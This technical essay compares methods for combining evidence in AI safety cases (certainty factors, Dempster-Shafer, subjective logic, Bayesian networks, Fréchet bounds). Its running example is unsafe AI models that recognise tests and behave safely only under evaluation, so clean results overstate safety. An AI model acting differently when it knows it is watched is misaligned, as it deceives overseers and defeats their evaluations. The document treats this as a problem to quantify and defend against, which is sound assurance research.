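One clean result gives a CF of 0.711 with or without the intermediate claim. With the claim, a second raises the CF to 0.790 instead of 0.917, and a third raises it to 0.799 instead of 0.976. Further clean results can't raise it above 0.8, so confidence starting from even odds can't exceed 83.3%. The limit on the CF is 1 minus the share of unsafe models that behave safely under test. The limit on confidence would be 95.2% if that share were one in 20, and 66.7% if it were one in two. After a few clean results, it is more useful to find out how many unsafe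 models recognise tests than to run another test of the same kind.

The intermediate claim also changes how mixed results affect confidence. If the benchmark and red-team report are clean and the audit raises an alarm, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 for the intermediate claim, so it cancels one of the clean results. The remaining clean result gives a CF of 0.711 and a confidence of 77.6%, compared with 61.8% under independence. Confidence is higher because unsafe models in this case tend to pass everything or fail everything, so a single alarm among clean results is more likely to be a false alarm about a safe model.

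The repair is less exact when the only result is an alarm. MYCIN applies a rule only when the evidence supports its condition, so the assessor needs another rule: "if behaviour under test is not safe, the model is not safe (-1)". One alarm then gives -0.889 instead of the correct -0.865.

An intermediate claim works well when one common cause affects a whole group of results, but it is harder to use when the groups overlap. For example, if the benchmark shares a grader with the red team and a test report with the audit, the assessor would have to place the benchmark under two intermediate claims and would count its evidence twice toward the main claim.

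### The alarm and the earthquake

Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and hears on the radio that there has been one. An earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm is sounding, so the rules raise the CF for the alarm, which in turn raises the CF for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. It should have fallen, because the earthquake explains the alarm without a burglar.

Heckerman also gives probabilities for the story, from which one can calculate the correct changes. When Holmes hears the news after both neighbours' reports, the probability that the alarm is sounding rises from 17% to 73%, and the probability of a burglary falls from 0.16% to 0.06%.

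Evidence that a model recognises tests has the same effect in the worked case. Suppose that safe and unsafe models each have a one in five chance of recognising tests, and that the developer finds proof that this model does. It is now certain to behave safely under test. But models that recognise tests pass 90% of the time whether they are safe or not, so the three clean results are no longer evidence of safety. Confidence should drop from 83.3% to 50%.

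With a rule that infers safe behaviour under test from test recognition, the CF for safety would instead rise from 0.799 to 0.8, and it would reach 0.8 even if nobody had run an evaluation. The developer could then claim 83.3% confidence just by showing that the model knows when it is being tested.

Heckerman draws on Pearl's distinction between reasoning from effect to cause and reasoning from cause to effect. The neighbours' reaction to the alarm supports the claim that it sounded, and that support can pass on to the burglary, but support from the earthquake should not, because the earthquake is another cause of the alarm. In a safety case, clean results are effects of safe behaviour under test, so their support for that behaviour can pass on to the main claim. Test recognition is a cause of that behaviour, so its support must not pass on to the main claim.

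An obvious patch is to add a rule that counts test recognition directly against safety. A CF of -0.8 works in this example because it exactly offsets the 0.8 that comes through the intermediate claim. But the new rule is false on its own, because test recognition is equally common among safe and unsafe models. If a colleague later removed the rule from test recognition to safe behaviour under test, the patch would lower confidence in an untested model from 50% to 16.7%. In Heckerman and Horvitz's terms, the rules are syntactically modular, because the program still runs after someone deletes one, but not semantically modular, because the deletion can make another rule wrong.

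Heckerman and Horvitz's *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* represents the story correctly by using a separate rule for each combination of observations. A phone call has a CF of 0.8 for a burglary if no earthquake is announced, and 0.1 if one is. But if Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues in a garbled broadcast, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues. Evidence that a model recognized a test often consists of many small clues, such as remarks in a transcript and signs in the model's internal activity.

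### Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. The assessor divides a total mass of 1 among "safe", "unsafe" and "safe or unsafe". Mass on "safe or unsafe" is uncommitted and represents not knowing which is true. Belief in safety is the mass on "safe", and the plausibility of safety is that mass plus the uncommitted mass. MYCIN's team learned of the theory after Shafer's book appeared in 1976, and several parts of the CF model turned out to be special cases of it.

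A clean result in the worked case puts a mass of 0.711 on "safe" and leaves 0.289 uncommitted. To combine two results, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses and gives each product to whatever the two statements have in common:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\, m_2(C)$$

Here $K$ is the sum of the products for contradictory pairs, such as "safe" from one result and "unsafe" from another. The three clean results do not contradict each other, so $K$ is zero. The combined uncommitted mass is the product of the three individual uncommitted masses, 0.289³, or 0.024. Belief in safety is therefore 0.976, the same as MYCIN's.

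For two clean results and an alarm, Dempster's rule gives "safe" a belief of 0.597 and a plausibility of 0.652. These numbers differ from MYCIN's CF of 0.382 but represent the same evidence. The plausibility of "unsafe" is 0.403, and the ratio of the two plausibilities is 1.62, which is the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule gives for independent results. An assessor who reports belief and plausibility instead of a CF still assumes independence.

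We can read the 0.711 as the probability that a source is reliable, assuming that an unreliable source gives us no information. The probability that three independent sources are all unreliable is 0.024. If all three come from one telephone interview, that probability is 0.289, and belief should stay at 0.711.

Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, introduced a rule that gives this answer. Dempster's rule assumes that the bodies of evidence are distinct. Denœux's "cautious rule" is for sources that are reliable but may overlap. For results that each support only "safe", let the weight $w$ be the mass that a result leaves uncommitted. The two rules are then

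$$\text{Dempster: } w = w_1 w_2 w_3 \qquad\qquad \text{cautious: } w = \min(w_1, w_2, w_3)$$

and belief in safety is $1 - w$ in both cases. The smallest weight belongs to the strongest result, so the cautious rule keeps that result and ignores the others. For the worked case it gives 0.711. It handles more complicated evidence by first breaking it down into simple pieces of this kind, using a decomposition by Philippe Smets, and then taking the smallest weight for each piece.

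Denœux emphasises that the rule is idempotent, meaning that combining a piece of evidence with itself changes nothing. *Can the minimum rule of possibility theory be extended to belief functions?* (2009) describes idempotence as the usual requirement when the dependence between sources is poorly known, because it prevents double counting. The more general justification is the least commitment principle, which Destercke and Dubois (2011) state informally as never presupposing more belief than is justified. Several rules can be said to follow it. Destercke and Dubois mention one by Cattaneo, for example, that first minimises the conflict between the sources.

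The cautious rule suits the Chernobyl reports, which add nothing to one another. It is too pessimistic about three clean evaluations, giving a confidence of 77.6% instead of the correct 83.3%, because most unsafe models don't recognise tests and each new test is another chance to catch them. The error is much larger when one result is an alarm. The rule then counts only one of the two clean results against the alarm, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.47 and a confidence of 31.9% instead of the correct 77.6%. Under this rule, a single alarm of this strength outweighs any number of clean results.

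Despite its name, the rule doesn't guarantee a lower limit either. Suppose the same 26% of unsafe models pass both the benchmark and the red-team exercise, but each raises false alarms on different safe models, so only 80% of safe models pass both. Two clean results then have a CF of 0.675, less than 0.711.

*Idempotent conjunctive combination by distance minimization* explains that the weights exist only if some mass remains uncommitted. An assessor who entered an ordinary posterior, such as 0.776 for "safe" and 0.224 for "unsafe", would leave no mass uncommitted and so couldn't use the rule.

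### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic uses the same three-way division. An opinion consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1, and a base rate $a$, which works like a prior. The opinion corresponds to a probability of $b + au$. Jøsang offers different rules for combining opinions, and the assessor has to choose one to suit the sources. For two opinions, the belief after cumulative and averaging fusion is

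$$b_{\text{cumulative}} = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2} \qquad\qquad b_{\text{averaging}} = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{u_1 + u_2}$$

Jøsang justifies both cumulative and averaging fusion by counting observations. In an opinion, the ratio of belief to uncertainty, $b/u$, is proportional to the number of favourable observations behind it. If two observers watched a process at different times, they saw different events, so cumulative fusion adds their counts. If they watched it at the same time, they saw the same events, so averaging fusion averages their counts.

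Each clean result has a belief of 0.711 and an uncertainty of 0.289, so its $b/u$ ratio is 2.46. Cumulative fusion of three results triples the ratio to 7.38, which corresponds to a belief of 0.881. Averaging leaves the ratio at 2.46 and the belief at 0.711.

At a base rate of 0.5, an opinion with a belief of 0.711 corresponds to a probability of 0.856, which is higher than the 0.776 that Bayes' rule gives after one clean result. To start from 0.776, the assessor has to enter a belief of 0.552 and an uncertainty of 0.448. Cumulative fusion of three such opinions then gives a probability of 0.893, and averaging them gives 0.776.

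| Method | Three clean results, each starting at 0.711 | Confidence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's formula | 0.976 | 97.6% |
| Dempster's rule | 0.976 | 97.6% |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.881 | 89.3% |
| Intermediate claim | 0.799 | 83.3% |
| Cautious rule | 0.711 | 77.6% |
| Averaging fusion | 0.711 | 77.6% |

Cumulative fusion comes fairly close to the correct 83.3%, but only by chance. It treats the results as separate observations, so the confidence it produces keeps rising as they accumulate. After ten clean results it reaches 96.2%, while the correct figure is still 83.3%.

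Averaging gives the same answer as the cautious rule here because the three results are equally strong. If one result has a belief of 0.889 and the other 0.444, the cautious rule keeps 0.889 but averaging gives 0.815, so a second favourable result reduces belief. That may be reasonable when two graders scored the same transcripts, since the less impressed grader could have noticed a problem that the other missed. It makes less sense for two different sets of test items, because a weak pass on one set is no reason to doubt a strong pass on the other.

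A fixed rule for combining the three CFs can't be right in general. Suppose that no unsafe model recognised tests, and that each passed any evaluation with probability 0.26, independently of the others. Three clean results would then justify a confidence of 97.6%. With one in five unsafe models recognising tests, they justify 83.3%. Each clean result has a CF of 0.711 in both situations, so a rule that uses only those CFs must give the same answer in both.

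## Bayesian updating when results share a cause

Bayesian updating can treat the common cause as a separate variable. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their direct dependencies, with probabilities from which an assessor can compute any posterior. In the worked case, adding one variable lowers the confidence after three clean results from 97.6% to 83.3%. Certainty factors with an intermediate claim gave the same figure.

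### Drawing the network

The network has five yes-or-no variables: the claim that the model is safe, the common cause, and the results of the benchmark, the red-team exercise and the audit. The common cause is that the tests do not show the model's real behaviour, because the model recognises them. Arrows run from both the claim and the common cause to each result. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second may depend on the first.

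As Heckerman explains, each missing arrow represents an assumption of independence. No arrow joins the benchmark to the audit, so someone who already knew whether the model was safe and whether it recognised tests would learn nothing about the audit from the benchmark. No arrow joins the claim to the common cause, so safe and unsafe models are equally likely to recognise tests. Heckerman has the assessor draw the arrows before choosing any numbers, because people judge independence much more easily than they estimate probabilities.

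The worked case then needs these pass rates:

| | Safe model passes each test | Unsafe model passes each test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show real behaviour (probability 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tests do not show it (probability 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average pass rate of unsafe models is still 0.26.

If C is the claim, M the common cause and R₁ to R₃ the results, the probability of any combination is a product with one factor per variable:

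$$P(C, M, R_1, R_2, R_3) = P(C)\,P(M)\,P(R_1 \mid C, M)\,P(R_2 \mid C, M)\,P(R_3 \mid C, M)$$

A full description of five yes-or-no variables takes 31 probabilities. This product takes at most 14: one for the claim, one for the common cause and four for each result.

### A ceiling on confidence

To find how often an unsafe model passes all three tests, the assessor multiplies the pass rates separately for models that recognise tests and models that don't, and only then averages:

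$$P(\text{three clean} \mid \text{unsafe}) = 0.2 \times 0.9^3 + 0.8 \times 0.1^3 = 0.1466$$

Under independence, the figure was 0.26³, or 0.0176, so about eight times as many unsafe models get through. Almost all of them recognise tests.

| Clean results | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from 0.5 | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.260 | 3.46 | 77.6% | 77.6% |
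| 2 | 0.810 | 0.170 | 4.76 | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.147 | 4.97 | 83.3% | 97.6% |

The first result counts in full. The second adds five percentage points and the third less than one. For n clean results, dividing both probabilities by 0.9ⁿ gives

$$L_n = \frac{0.9^n}{0.2 \times 0.9^n + 0.8 \times 0.1^n} = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8 \times (1/9)^n}$$

The second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero as tests accumulate, but the 0.2 stays, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/0.2, or 5. Starting from even odds, this limits confidence to 83.3%, the same limit as with certainty factors. Reaching 95% confidence requires posterior odds of 19 to 1, so with these tests an assessor has to start from odds of at least 3.8 to 1, a prior of 79%.

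The ceiling is flat only because unsafe models that recognise tests pass exactly as often as safe models do. The next table varies their pass rate and leaves everything else unchanged:

| Clean results | They pass with probability 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 82.7% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 83.3% | 62.9% |

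At 0.8, they fail slightly more often than safe models, so confidence keeps rising, though slowly. At 0.95, they trigger fewer false alarms than safe models do, and each clean result from the third onwards lowers confidence. A safe model would, on average, raise about two false alarms in 20 tests, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the model is giving testers the results they want to see. The 0.95 is only an illustration, but it is a reason to be wary of any rule under which a clean result can only raise confidence.

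### Evidence about the common cause

After three clean results, a fourth test of the same kind would raise confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Making the tests harder to recognise raises it far more. If only 5% of models recognise them, three clean results have a likelihood ratio of 19.5 and give 95.1% confidence. Even one clean result from such a test gives 86.5%, more than any number of results from the original tests can give.

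The developer could also investigate whether this model recognises the tests. If it does, the clean results provide no evidence and confidence returns to 50%. If it does not, the likelihood ratio is 9³, or 729, and confidence rises to 99.9%.

The clean results raise the probability of test recognition from 20% to 33%, because models that recognise tests pass more often on average. Before investigating, the assessor should therefore expect a one in three chance that confidence will drop to 50% and a two in three chance that it will rise to 99.9%. The weighted average of these outcomes is the present 83.3%, since an assessor cannot expect an investigation to raise or lower confidence on average. The investigation is still valuable to a developer who requires 95% confidence before deployment, because it has a two in three chance of meeting that requirement, while more tests of the old kind could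 never meet it.

A real investigation would make mistakes. Suppose it detects test recognition in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. After three clean results, confidence is 94.9% if the investigation reports no recognition and 60.0% if it reports recognition.

Another option is an evaluation that the common cause cannot affect, such as an analysis of records from real use. If it has the same pass rates as the others, 0.9 and 0.26, but is independent of them, a clean result multiplies the existing ratio of 4.97 by the full 3.46, which brings confidence to 94.5%.

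Confidence returns to exactly 50% because there is no arrow between the claim and the common cause. If unsafe models recognised tests 20% of the time and safe ones only 10%, proof that a model recognised the test would count against it, and confidence would fall to 33%. Confidence before the investigation would still be 83.3%, because safe models pass at the same rate whether or not they recognise a test.

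### An alarm beside two clean results

In the network, an alarm counts for much less after two clean results than on its own. Among unsafe models that have passed two tests, 95% recognise tests, and those models fail the third test no more often than safe models do. An alarm from the audit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.73, compared with 0.135 if it had been the first result.

| Clean results out of three | Confidence with the common cause | Confidence if independent |
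|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.3% | 97.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 61.8% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Assuming independence therefore gives too much confidence after a perfect record and too little after a mixed one. A developer who corrected for dependence by subtracting a few points from every result would make the second error worse.

These figures don't apply to a demonstrated failure that disproves the claim, which no number of clean results can outweigh.

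### Scores with correlated errors

Many evaluations give a score instead of a pass or fail. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled sources that each estimate the same quantity with some error. They focused mainly on jointly normal errors, which are mathematically tractable, and found that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

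When all the errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation r, that number follows from the variance of the average of n scores:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

An average of m independent scores has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Kohli used the same formula to count effective graders. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5, any number of evaluations counts as at most two independent ones.

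Suppose the claim is that a model's true safety score is at least 80, each evaluation has a standard error of 6 points, and the average score is 86. Starting with no opinion about the true score, an assessor would get:

| Evaluations | Worth, at r = 0.5 | Confidence at r = 0.5 | Confidence at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
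| Unlimited | 2 | 92.1% | 100% |

Each error in this example behaves like the sum of a shared part and a separate part. Averaging removes the separate parts but leaves the shared part, which has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Clemen and Winkler likewise report that the value of further information can fall very rapidly and has a limit. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, a 1991 note that explains their formula for correlated experts intuitively, calls the result surprising.

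The formula assumes that the errors average zero, so if a grader is known to be too generous, the assessor should subtract that bias first. The correlation r is between errors on the same model, not between two benchmarks' scores across many models.

Applying the formula to pass-or-fail results can also mislead. Among the unsafe models in the worked case, two results have a correlation of 0.53, so three results would count as 1.45 independent ones. Raising the likelihood ratio of 3.46 to that power gives a confidence of 85.9%, close to the correct 83.3%. But as clean results accumulate, the formula's confidence approaches 91.2%, while the correct figure stays at 83.3%.

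Some dependence comes from shared data, and an assessor can correct for it without estimating a correlation. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses experts whose opinions depend on each other because they have seen some of the same information. If two refusal tests have 400 prompts each and share 200 of them, an assessor can count the 600 different prompts once. In Kaur's example, an unsafe model answers harmfully once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one once in 200. At those rates, 600 prompts with no harmful answers give a likelihood ratio of about 21, which raises the probability that the model is acceptable from 50% to 95.4%. Counting 800 prompts would give a ratio of 56 and a probability of 98.3%. The smaller count is right if a repeated prompt always gets the same answer, and slightly too cautious if the answers vary.

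### Testing and formal verification

Barrett and colleagues suggested looking at arguments with several diverse branches, as well as chains of claims that must all hold. Engineers of safety-critical software have long used such "multi-legged" arguments. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to calculate how much confidence a second leg adds.

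The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. In the first leg, engineers run the system on thousands of test cases, and an oracle (the procedure for deciding whether each output is right) finds no failures. In the second leg, they formally verify the system, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Either leg can mislead, because a bad oracle misses failures and a proof against a wrong specification is weak evidence of safety.

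The specification is the common cause. It directly affects the oracle, the system's true failure rate and the outcome of the verification. The true failure rate also affects the verification and the tests, and the oracle affects the tests. Littlewood and Wright assumed the worst case, in which any system passes a proof against a wrong specification and any system passes tests judged by a wrong oracle. The full model has 12 adjustable numbers besides the threshold in the claim.

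In one example, they assumed an infallible proof procedure, a 20% chance that the specification was wrong, and 4,602 tests without a failure. Under these same assumptions, the final doubt was 0.00022 if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, and 0.098, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle was always wrong in those cases.

Their best-known example is more encouraging. Testing alone and verification alone each leave a doubt of 0.12, and together they leave 0.045. That is about three times the 0.0144 an assessor would get by multiplying the two doubts, but still much lower than the doubt left by either method alone.

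However, this example is inconsistent. The paper describes the correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively associated, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities it lists, which produce the 0.045, have a covariance of -0.075. They make the oracle right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, and only 38% of the time when the specification is right. With a covariance of +0.075, the paper's own formula gives a doubt of about 0.09 for both legs together, compared with 0.13 for testing alone and 0.12 for verification alone. This smaller benefit seems more realistic, since engineers usually derive the oracle from the specification and the authors themselves expect a positive association. In another of the paper's examples, where the association is positive, the doubt is 0.074 after testing alone, 0.12 after verification alone and 0.062 after both.

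Passing tests can even lower confidence. In one case, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident in the claim, but confidence drops to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The assessor had expected the system to be acceptable but imperfect, with a typical failure rate of about 1 in 2,500, which would have produced about seven failures. A broken oracle that misses failures explains the perfect record better. It also suggests that the specification is wrong, which makes a bad system more likely. Passing tests also lowered confidence in the worked case when unsafe models that recognised tests passed more often than safe ones.

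A second leg can also undo part of the first. In another case, the prior confidence is 80.0%:

| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification only | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Each leg supports the claim on its own, but adding the proof to the tests multiplies the doubt about the claim by almost 90. With these numbers, every system passes a proof against a wrong specification, but only about one in 100 passes against a correct one. The successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If it is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, and the 10,006 tests then provide no evidence for the claim.

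Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search and don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs. Their worst-case assumptions may have contributed to the results. They found no case in which adding supportive tests to a supportive proof lowered confidence, though in one case the tests raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%. They proved that failure-free tests cannot lower confidence in the stricter claim that the system is perfect, since a perfect system always passes. They concluded that an assessor who only feeds numbers into a network program could easily miss such behaviour and trust the output too much.

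*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adapts this network and adds a check on the common cause by requiring evidence that the specification is clear enough to derive good tests from. Without this evidence, successful tests give 99.49% confidence that the software is correct, but an incorrect system would pass them 33% of the time. With it, an incorrect system would pass 13% of the time, and confidence after successful tests rises to 99.85%, which cuts the remaining doubt by about 70% without any extra tests.

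### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this question. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Bovens and Hartmann argued in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) that the thesis is not always true.

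In their model, an instrument has a probability r of being reliable. A reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. Suppose a scientist has two positive reports on the same question. They could come from one instrument used twice or from two separate instruments. Two separate instruments give stronger confirmation if and only if

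$$2(1-a)(1-r) < 1$$

This always holds if either a or r is at least one half, but it fails when r = 0.3 and a = 0.2. Two positive reports from one instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 11.7, compared with 9.9 for two from separate instruments. A randomiser that gives a positive report only one time in five would rarely give two, so two positive reports from a single instrument are good evidence that it is reliable. With separate instruments, each report is evidence only about the reliability of its own instrument.

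Bovens and Hartmann also considered a single instrument that tests two different predictions of a hypothesis, where a second positive report can reduce confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose each prediction comes true with probability 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, and the instrument is equally likely to be reliable or a randomiser that gives a positive report 90% of the time. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, the first positive report raises confidence in it to 54.5%, and the second lowers it to 52.3%. A reliable instrument would seldom find both predictions true, so the assessor begins to suspect that the instrument is a randomiser.

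In the first reply, *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) modelled an unreliable source as systematically biased instead of as a randomiser. A biased source gives the same report every time, so consulting it again reveals nothing about its reliability. Under this model, two independent sources always confirm more than one source used twice. But Claveau also considered partly independent sources, and found cases in which more independence meant less confirmation.

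Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced those cases to Claveau's way of measuring partial independence, which he found inconsistent. The cases disappear under a simpler measure, but Landes does not regard the thesis as vindicated, because the original counterexamples remain. Landes and Osimani (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, assume that reliable sources can make mistakes and that unreliable ones tend to favour the hypothesis. The thesis sometimes fails under these assumptions too. *The variety-of-evidence thesis* (2017) reports that the thesis can fail no matter how likely the sources are to be reliable.

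For AI evaluations, the type of common cause determines which side of this debate applies. Test recognition is similar to Claveau's biased source, because an unsafe model that recognises tests passes nearly all of them. If each evaluation in the worked case instead had an independent 20% chance of failing to show the model's real behaviour, three clean results would give 97.6% rather than 83.3%, so variety would help a great deal in that case.

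More generally, if a cause affects all the tests in the same way, sharing it makes an unsafe model more likely to pass them all. Passes that share a cause can be stronger evidence of safety than independent passes only if sharing also makes a safe model more likely to pass everything, and by a larger factor. This can't happen with test recognition, which doesn't affect how often safe models pass. It could happen with a grader that might be raising random alarms about most models, safe or unsafe, because three clean verdicts from one grader would be good evidence that it doesn't have this fault. Most developers would notice such a fault, so this is probably less of a worry in practice than a grader that misses harmful answers.

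### Where the extra probabilities come from

The network's answer depends on numbers that the test results do not supply. Knowing that unsafe models pass a test at a rate of 0.26 is not enough, because many combinations of a common cause's probability and two pass rates average to 0.26. Counting how many known unsafe models pass a given test, a given pair of tests and all three would narrow this down. In the worked case, those shares are 26%, 17% and 14.7%. If the three tests are alike and have one common cause, the shares are enough to recover the cause's probability of 0.2 and the pass rates of 0.9 with it and 0.1 without it. Measuring the shares precisely would take a large collection of models with known faults. Those models should also recognise tests about as often as real unsafe models do, which is hard to verify.

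Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the probabilities in their example were "plucked from the air". They still think the exercise is useful, because assessors have to consider how the parts of an argument depend on each other to estimate the numbers, and can see which dependencies matter by changing the numbers. They recommend simpler calculations by default and a network only where the dependencies are complex. A safety argument also can't be turned into a network automatically, because it leaves out many of the relationships that the network has to include.

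Evidence is overcounted again if the assessor leaves out a common cause. Suppose an investigation has shown that the model doesn't recognise tests, so the assessor reports 99.9% confidence. But the benchmark and the red team use the same grader, and there is a 5% chance that it has a fault that lets unsafe models pass each evaluation 90% of the time. Suppose also that the average pass rate of unsafe models is still 0.1 on each evaluation, so neither looks wrong on its own. The correct confidence is then 99.4%, with more than four times as much doubt as the assessor reported.

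## Choosing a figure when the dependence is unknown

The confidence of 83.3% in the worked case depends on an estimate that one in five models recognises tests. Often nobody can defend such an estimate. An assessor can then show how the confidence changes with the estimate, or calculate limits that hold for any form of dependence. The assessor can also use a simple rule for combining confidences, or assume the worst prior consistent with what an expert will assert, as one branch of reliability research does.

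### Varying the probability of test recognition

The next table repeats the calculation for different probabilities of test recognition, keeping the prior and the pass rates with and without recognition fixed.

| Probability that a model recognises tests | Unsafe models that pass one test | Likelihood ratio of three clean results | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 729 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 19.5 | 95.1% |
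| 0.2 | 26% | 4.97 | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.00 | 66.6% |

A range from 66.6% to 99.9% reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help much with a decision, so the assessor should also report the probability of test recognition at which the decision changes. If the developer requires 95% confidence, that probability has to be below 5.1%. The limit is 11% for 90% confidence and 0.9% for 99%. Judging whether a probability is below 5% is easier than estimating it. If studies of similar models suggest a probability of roughly one in three, the developer doesn't need a more precise estimate to know that these tests are not enough.

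After several clean results, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 divided by the probability of test recognition. The highest tolerable probability is therefore roughly the prior odds divided by the required odds. From even odds, a requirement of 95% confidence (19 to 1) gives 1/19, or 5.3%. An assessor who starts at 80% confidence (4 to 1) can tolerate 4/19, or about 21%.

As the second column of the table shows, raising the probability of test recognition also raises the share of unsafe models that pass a single test. If the developer has measured that share at 26%, most rows of the table are impossible. Unsafe models that recognise tests pass 90% of the time, so they can make up at most 29% of unsafe models. Keeping the share at 26% means adjusting the pass rate of the other unsafe models. Confidence is then 97.6% if no unsafe model recognises tests, 93.9% if one in 20 does, and 77.6% at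 the maximum of 29%. Measuring the pass rate of a single test therefore removes both ends of the range, and it lowers the tolerable probability of test recognition for 95% confidence to 3.5%.

An assessor willing to weight the possible values needs only their weighted average. With equal weights, 0 and 0.5 average 0.25, which gives a confidence of 79.9%. Averaging the two confidences, 99.9% and 66.6%, into 83.2% would be a mistake, because three clean results are evidence for the higher probability, 0.5.

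*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic to vary an assumption in a similar way. It compares full belief, partial belief and total disbelief in the assumption, and finds that less belief lowers both the estimated probability of the top claim and the certainty of that estimate. The paper labels its last case "full uncertainty", although it assigns all the weight to disbelief. The difference matters here because certainty that the model recognises tests would lower confidence to 50%, while not knowing whether it does leaves confidence anywhere in the range.

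### Limits that hold for any dependence

Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are the lowest and highest probability a combination of events can have, given only their separate probabilities. For n events that all have to happen, they are

$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The upper limit holds because the events cannot all happen together more often than the least likely one happens. The lower limit comes from adding up the failures as if none overlapped. Each evaluation in the worked case wrongly flags 10 of every 100 safe models. If the three evaluations flag different models, 30 safe models are flagged and 70 pass all three. If they all flag the same models, 90 pass all three.

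For unsafe models, the upper limit is 26 in 100. The lower limit is zero, because the three groups of 26 need not overlap. The weakest possible evidence combines the fewest safe models with the most unsafe ones:

$$L_{\min} = \frac{0.7}{0.26} = 2.69$$

From even odds, this gives a confidence of 72.9%. At the other extreme, no unsafe model passes all three, and confidence is 100%.

One clean result has a likelihood ratio of 3.46 and gives a confidence of 77.6%, so three clean results can be weaker evidence than one. As with the cautious rule, an assessor who keeps only the strongest result may still be too confident.

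If the evaluations never raise false alarms, the strongest single result gives a lower limit on the combined confidence. Every safe model then passes every evaluation, and the share of unsafe models that pass them all can't exceed their lowest pass rate on any one evaluation. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore at least as high as that of the strongest single result.

The Fréchet limit is too pessimistic to serve as the reported confidence. It falls as clean results accumulate, to 65.8% after five and 43.5% after eight, which is below the prior. The arrangement behind it is also strange. With three tests, it requires that every unsafe model pass all of them or fail all of them, and that no safe model fail more than one. Two clean results and an alarm would then prove that the model is safe. Hardly any assessor would believe that, but ruling it out takes some knowledge of how the results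 depend on each other. Even a little helps:

| What the assessor knows | Safe models that pass all three | Unsafe models that pass all three | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the separate pass rates | 70–90% | 0–26% | 72.9–100% |
| Also that 17% of unsafe models pass any given pair of tests | 70–90% | 8–17% | 80.5–91.8% |
| Also that false alarms are independent | 72.9% | 8–17% | 81.1–90.1% |

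The 8% follows from how many unsafe models pass each pair of evaluations. Of every 100 unsafe models, 26 pass the benchmark. Of those 26, 17 also pass the red-team exercise and 17 also pass the audit, so at least 8 pass all three. The assessor gets this narrower range without knowing why the results are related.

### Rules for diverse, nested and disjoint evidence

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a method that needs less data and no network. They had previously multiplied the confidences of all the subclaims under a claim, or added up the doubts. Both calculations lowered the confidence at each step up the argument, whatever its shape, so Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose the calculation based on how the subclaims support the claim.

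**Diverse evidence** addresses the same claim in independent ways, so the combined doubt is the product of the individual doubts. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis (checking the code without running it) gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

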